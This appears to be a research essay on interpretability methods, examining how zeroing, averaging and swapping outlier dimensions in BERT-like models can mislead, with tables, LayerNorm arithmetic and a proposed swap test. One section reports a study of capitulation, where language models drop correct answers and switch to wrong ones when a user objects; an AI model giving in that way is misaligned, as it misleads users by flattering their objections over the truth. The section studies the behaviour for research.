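They had the edited models fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text and measured the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

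| Model | No edit | Most damaging outlier removed | One ordinary dimension removed | All outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 | 2.03 | 7.85 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 3.22 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 3.21 | 1.95 | 6.92 |
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.26 | 2.93 |

Removing one dimension from RoBERTa raised its perplexity from about 7 to about 187. With both of its outlier dimensions removed, the model also got unmasked words wrong. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, it replaced the title with "lock" and predicted "never" for the masked word "released". Removing two random dimensions changed almost nothing.

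Rudman and colleagues proposed that removing outliers harms a model because they store task knowledge. But the models in this table were not fine-tuned, so they had no film-review or question-matching training to lose. They lost something that ordinary word prediction requires, and a fine-tuned model would probably lose it too.

The effect was much weaker in GPT-2, the model that best supports the view of Rudman and colleagues. In a 770-million-parameter version, disabling the most damaging dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, although disabling six at once multiplied perplexity by more than 300. GPT-2 has no LayerNorm at the end of a layer, so the team had to disable dimensions by zeroing the weights that write to them.

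### Removing them before or after fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE and removed dimensions 308 and 381 from the fine-tuned models. In a second experiment, they removed the two dimensions before fine-tuning. The table gives the change in each score, in points.

| Task | Full model | 308 removed after | 381 removed after | Both removed after | Both removed before |
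|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| CoLA | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| MNLI | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| QQP | 89.8 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
| RTE | 61.7 | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| MRPC | 87.2 | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

Removing random pairs of ordinary dimensions after fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on average over 1,000 pairs. So a fine-tuned model depends heavily on these two dimensions, but BERT can learn every task almost as well without them. The large losses in the fifth column therefore show that the other weights came to depend on the two dimensions during training, not that the tasks require anything only these dimensions can hold.

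This conclusion requires that the zeroed weights stayed near zero during fine-tuning, and the team does not report freezing them. Freezing would make little difference on the small tasks. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so four passes in batches of 64 take about 160 steps. At the team's step size of 0.00005, Adam could move a weight by only about 0.01 in those steps, while the original γ for dimension 308 ranges from 0.27 to 1.67. Yet BERT lost only 0.7 points on RTE, compared with 10.0 when the team removed the dimensions after fine-tuning. On a task as large as MNLI, the weights could have grown back much further.

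The two dimensions also interact. On SST-2, the separate losses add up to 4.0 points, but the loss from removing both is 20.8. On MRPC, removing both does slightly less damage than removing dimension 308 alone. The loss from removing a dimension therefore depends on what else has been removed, so it doesn't measure a fixed amount of knowledge stored in that dimension.

### How a zero changes every other dimension

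Setting a large value to zero affects the other dimensions too, because LayerNorm divides all of them by the representation's spread. Take a representation of 768 values, of which 767 are about 1 in size, half of them positive and half negative, and one is 100. The squared values average

(767 × 1 + 100²) / 768 ≈ 14.0

The mean is 0.13, so the spread is about √14.0, or 3.7. Two ordinary values of 1 and −1 are 2 apart before LayerNorm and about 0.53 apart after it. If you set the 100 to zero, the spread falls to about 1 and the same two values are still 2 apart after LayerNorm, so zeroing one dimension makes all the others about 3.7 times larger.

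For an outlier of size a among ordinary values of size 1, the enlargement is about

√(1 + a² / 768)

Deleting an outlier of 10 rescales the other values by a factor of 1.06, which a model might tolerate, but deleting an outlier of 100 rescales them by 3.7. The later blocks learned to work with the smaller values, so their output may go wrong even if the outlier held no information about the text. Much of the outlier's measured importance would then come from the rescaling. Replacing the 100 with an average of 90 would enlarge the other values by only 10%.

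In BERT, the enlargement happens in the LayerNorm after the next layer's attention block. It doesn't happen in the LayerNorm whose weights Kovaleva and colleagues set to zero, because that one divides by the spread before it applies γ and β. Their results don't show how much of the damage comes from this enlargement. One way to find out would be to record the divisor each LayerNorm uses on a text before the edit, then keep those divisors fixed after it.

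Rescaling can also hide importance. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads and followed the score of the correct next word. If S is the divisor in the final LayerNorm before the edit and S′ the divisor after it, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the original score is 15, the edit removes a contribution of 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one, S/S′, is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half of what the head contributed, because the smaller divisor enlarges the remaining contributions to the correct word's score. In one attention head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head contributed most, the divisor fell every time after zeroing, 99% of the time after averaging and 91% of the time after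 replacing the output with one from unrelated text. Zeroing sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though the head had contributed positively to it.

So zeroing tends to exaggerate the importance of a very large value, but it doesn't give a reliable upper limit.

### One late layer or every layer

Kovaleva and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that zeroing a dominant dimension in a late layer often hardly changes a model's predictions. But Kovaleva and colleagues also removed BERT's two outliers from only some of the layers:

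| Layers edited | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 |
| 1 only | 2.33 |
| 12 only | 2.40 |
| 11–12 | 2.67 |
| 9–12 | 2.81 |
| 7–12 | 2.87 |
| 1–12 | 4.53 |

The edit raises perplexity by about 10% when applied only to the last layer and more than ninefold when applied to all 12. The two studies' results therefore agree where their edits are similar.

An edit in the first layer alone also does little, probably because later layers restore the value. The β for dimension 308 in the second layer is −0.68, compared with an average of −0.03, so the second LayerNorm puts an unusual value in that position regardless of the first layer's output. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers, who removed large parts of BERT without much harm, missed the outliers because they did not remove the same position from every layer.

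But position explains only part of the effect. When the team removed the 12 largest β values anywhere in the model, together with their γs, the loss rose to 3.21, close to the 3.32 from removing dimension 308 in every layer. The two sets overlap, since 308 has the largest β in six of the 12 layers. The gap was wider when the team removed 24 pairs of weights, with a loss of 3.42 for the largest βs and 4.53 for the two outlier dimensions.

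Most of the damage in BERT comes from edits to earlier layers, so these results don't settle whether a classification head relies on an outlier in the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier.

### What each edit can establish

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a part of a model and does not inherently mean that the part is absent. For a dimension that usually lies between 80 and 120, zero is far outside the usual range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averaging and swapping delete what varies across a set of texts and keep what is constant. The researcher's choice of texts therefore determines what the edit removes. If all the texts are film reviews, averaging removes only the differences between them and keeps whatever the model uses to process film reviews in general.

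| Edit | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero in the finished model | The model needs some value in that position | It also removes a constant and may rescale the other dimensions |
| Set to zero before fine-tuning | The task can be learned without the dimension | It says nothing about what an ordinary fine-tuned model uses |
| Set to the average | The model needs the value to vary between texts | Other dimensions may hold the same information |
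| Swap with a text of the opposite label | The value can move the decision to the other answer | The new combination of values may never occur naturally |

The first and third rows differ most in Llama 2. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that setting its massive activations to zero ruined the model's performance, while replacing them with their average values did no harm.

Averaging can do more damage than deleting. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeroing parts of image-recognition networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages, possibly because many units in such networks are often at zero anyway. Averaging could cause a similar problem in a language model if an outlier separates two classes perfectly. If the outlier's value is near 30 for positive reviews and near −30 for negative ones, its average is near 0, a value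 no review produces.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) chooses the replacement value by searching for the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. If even the best constant seriously damages the model, the model must depend on the variation. The paper also excludes the first token from its zero ablations, a precaution that would be useful for Gemma's dimension 334.

A swap always uses a value that the model has produced. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends such replacements partly because they are more likely to be consistent with a model's outliers, and it advises averaging the effects over many replacements. This is different from inserting one average value. If half of the replacements raise a score by 3 and half lower it by 3, the model's answers may change often, but inserting the average value would leave the score unchanged.

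Averaging and swapping can also give opposite impressions of the same dimension. Suppose positive reviews have an average score of 4 and negative ones −4, and one dimension supplies 6 of the gap of 8. Replacing that dimension's value with its average lowers a typical positive review's score from 4 to 1, so the label stays positive. Swapping in the value from a typical negative review lowers the score to −2, so the label becomes negative. Averaging tests whether the other dimensions are enough to produce the label without this one, while swapping tests whether this one can outweigh them when it favors the opposite label.

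### Compensation by other parts of the model

If a researcher edits an early or middle layer, later blocks can partly undo the effect. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and define it as the actual change in the correct word's score minus the change in the edited part's own contribution. If an attention head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up 0.3. Using up to a million tokens per model, they found self-repair in many late-layer heads across models of different sizes and families. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to LayerNorm rescaling.

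A small effect from one edit is therefore weak evidence that a dimension is unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads directly by removing a set of attention heads in GPT-2 and ranking the other heads by how likely they are to have taken over. The ranking scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the score fell to about 0.40. This rules out the possibility that any equally harmful edit would identify the same backups. Holding the LayerNorm divisors constant raised the score from 0.94 to 0.98, so rescaling had been obscuring the backups rather than creating them.

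When researchers swap one dimension after a classifier's last layer, no later block can compensate for the change. But other dimensions may still encode the same answer, as BERT's seem to after fine-tuning, and the swap doesn't change them. If the label stays the same, the swapped dimension did not decide it alone, though it may still have contributed.

### Combinations that never occur

Swapping in a natural value can still produce an unnatural representation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single dimensions will eventually do this unless the natural representations fill a box aligned with the axes. For example, suppose the natural pairs of values fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second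 value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre.

Whether an unnatural representation matters depends on how the rest of the network processes it. Grant and colleagues built a small network with a unit that stays off for every natural input. When they added the average difference between classes A and B to one input of class B, the answer changed to class A, but only because the edit had turned on that unit. The result would have looked like a confirmation without showing how the network normally recognises class A. They recommend that researchers report how far their edits move representations from natural ones and repeat the edits in different contexts.

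A head that computes a weighted sum has no such hidden units. If a swap changes dimension i from x to x′, the score changes by exactly wᵢ(x′ − x), however unusual the resulting combination of values is. The input to the classification head is therefore the safest place to test the outlier view. The formula is not guaranteed to hold if the head has an additional nonlinear layer or if the swap is in an earlier layer.

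### Gates and controls in a study of giving in

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, November 2026) reports an unusually careful example of a reading test followed by an edit. Aamir and Bin Adil studied capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong one. They fixed their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data, and used 568 trivia questions, four kinds of objection and eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

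For each model, the researchers took questions on which it sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, and computed the average difference between its representations in the two cases. They used this difference as a direction to score questions left out of the calculation. They measured the results with AUROC, the chance that a case of giving in scores higher than a case of holding firm, so 0.5 is guessing. A direction passed validation if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and clearly higher than that of directions computed from shuffled labels.

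A positive control tested whether the method could find a direction that separates prompts containing an objection from prompts without one. The AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models, so the method can find a direction when the distinction is very easy, but it could still miss weaker signals.

The researchers removed the direction from every layer in three of the models. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

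| Model | AUROC | Gate | Switches before removal | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Many researchers would have reported the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B as a finding because it outperformed the shuffled-label control, but removing it had no clear effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the switches. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects the model's behavior.

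Three models are too few to establish this. The smaller Qwen model, meant as the negative control, does not establish that removing a useless direction has no effect. Its interval includes −4.8, the full effect found in the larger model, and the difference between the two Qwen results is about as large as the standard error of that difference. Removing a random or failed direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a better control. The evidence for a contrast with Llama is stronger, because Llama's interval excludes a drop of that size.

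The researchers also describe five hazards that changed their results, and most of them would affect an experiment on outlier dimensions:

- **Numerical precision.** Running the same model with less precise arithmetic changed about one verdict in ten.
- **Mixing two kinds of failure.** A model can switch to a wrong answer or give no answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, counting both together reversed the apparent order of two kinds of objection.
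- **Wording.** Some objections led the model to comment on the objection itself. A model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends. Between 50% and 99% of the cases that first looked like withdrawn answers were of this kind.
- **Software.** The program that allowed edits made Llama repeat itself endlessly in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in the usual program, even with no edit.
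- **Thresholds for large searches.** A significance rule that suited about 30 layers rejected real signals in a search over hundreds of attention heads.

Sixth, as their limitations section notes, the cases of giving in and holding firm always involved different kinds of objection, so a direction could partly track the wording of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer passed their individual thresholds, although these heads act too early to reflect whether the model is about to give in.

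### A test for the outlier dimension

For a classifier with a weighted-sum head, the first step needs no edit. It is to calculate how much of the score gap the outlier supplies, which is its weight times the difference between its class averages. Suppose positive reviews average 4 and negative ones −4, a gap of 8. The outlier is near 30 for positive reviews and near −30 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5 within each class, so a threshold at zero separates them perfectly. If its weight is 0.02, it supplies

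0.02 × 60 = 1.2

of the gap of 8, or 15%. The one-number rule would report complete success for a dimension that leaves 85% of the gap to the others.

The second step is to swap the outlier between reviews with opposite labels. This lowers a typical positive score from 4 to 2.8, so the model still classifies the review as positive. The swap flips only positive classifications with scores below 1.2. If scores within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, that is about 6% of the reviews the model calls positive. The outlier would have to supply more than half of the gap between typical positive and negative scores to flip a typical review.

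A full version of the test would go as follows:

1. Check on held-out reviews that the outlier predicts the model's own labels, and not only the correct ones, clearly better than shuffled labels would allow.
2. Swap the outlier's value between reviews that the model labels differently, just before the head and after the last LayerNorm, and count how many labels change.
3. Repeat the swap between reviews with the same label. Changes here come from variation unrelated to the answer.
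4. Repeat it with control dimensions. Some should have a similar variance but separate the classes poorly, and some should separate them equally well with an ordinary variance.
5. Swap all the other dimensions instead and leave the outlier in place.

In the last layer, the fifth step also checks the second. Replacing 767 values in a positive review with those from a negative one gives the same list of numbers as putting the positive review's outlier value into the negative review. If the researcher runs every pair in both directions, the two rates of change must therefore add up to 100%, and in the example they would be 6% and 94%. A rate above 50% for the outlier alone would mean that it outweighs all the other dimensions together in most pairs. In an earlier layer, the other tokens' representations stay unchanged, so the two rates need not add up to 100% and the fifth step becomes a separate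 test.

The test takes little compute, because a researcher who has the last-layer representations and the head's weights can calculate the result of every swap without running the model again. The 872 validation reviews of SST-2 contain about 190,000 pairs with opposite labels. Repeating the test for each of the four fine-tuning seeds would show whether the answer depends on chance in training. Given the hazards that Aamir and Bin Adil found, it would be safer to use the same software and precision for edited and unedited runs, since rounding alone can change the sign of a score close to zero.

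Each view of outlier dimensions predicts a different pattern:

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One outlier drives the decision | Swapping it changes most labels, while same-label swaps and control dimensions change few |
| It has a specialised role, such as favouring common words | Swapping it changes few labels, but in word prediction it shifts the output towards or away from common words |
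| It matters as a constant | Zeroing it does serious damage, while averaging or swapping it does almost none |
| It mainly distorts measurements | All three edits do little in a late layer, although the dimension dominates similarity scores |
| The answer is in many dimensions | Swapping any one changes few labels, but swapping a large random group changes many |

Some results would fall between these patterns. If swapping the outlier changed 6% of labels and swapping an ordinary dimension changed 0.1%, the outlier would be far more influential than the ordinary dimension but would still not decide most reviews. If swapping control dimensions that separate the classes equally well changed just as many labels, the outlier's large variance would have no special importance for the decision.
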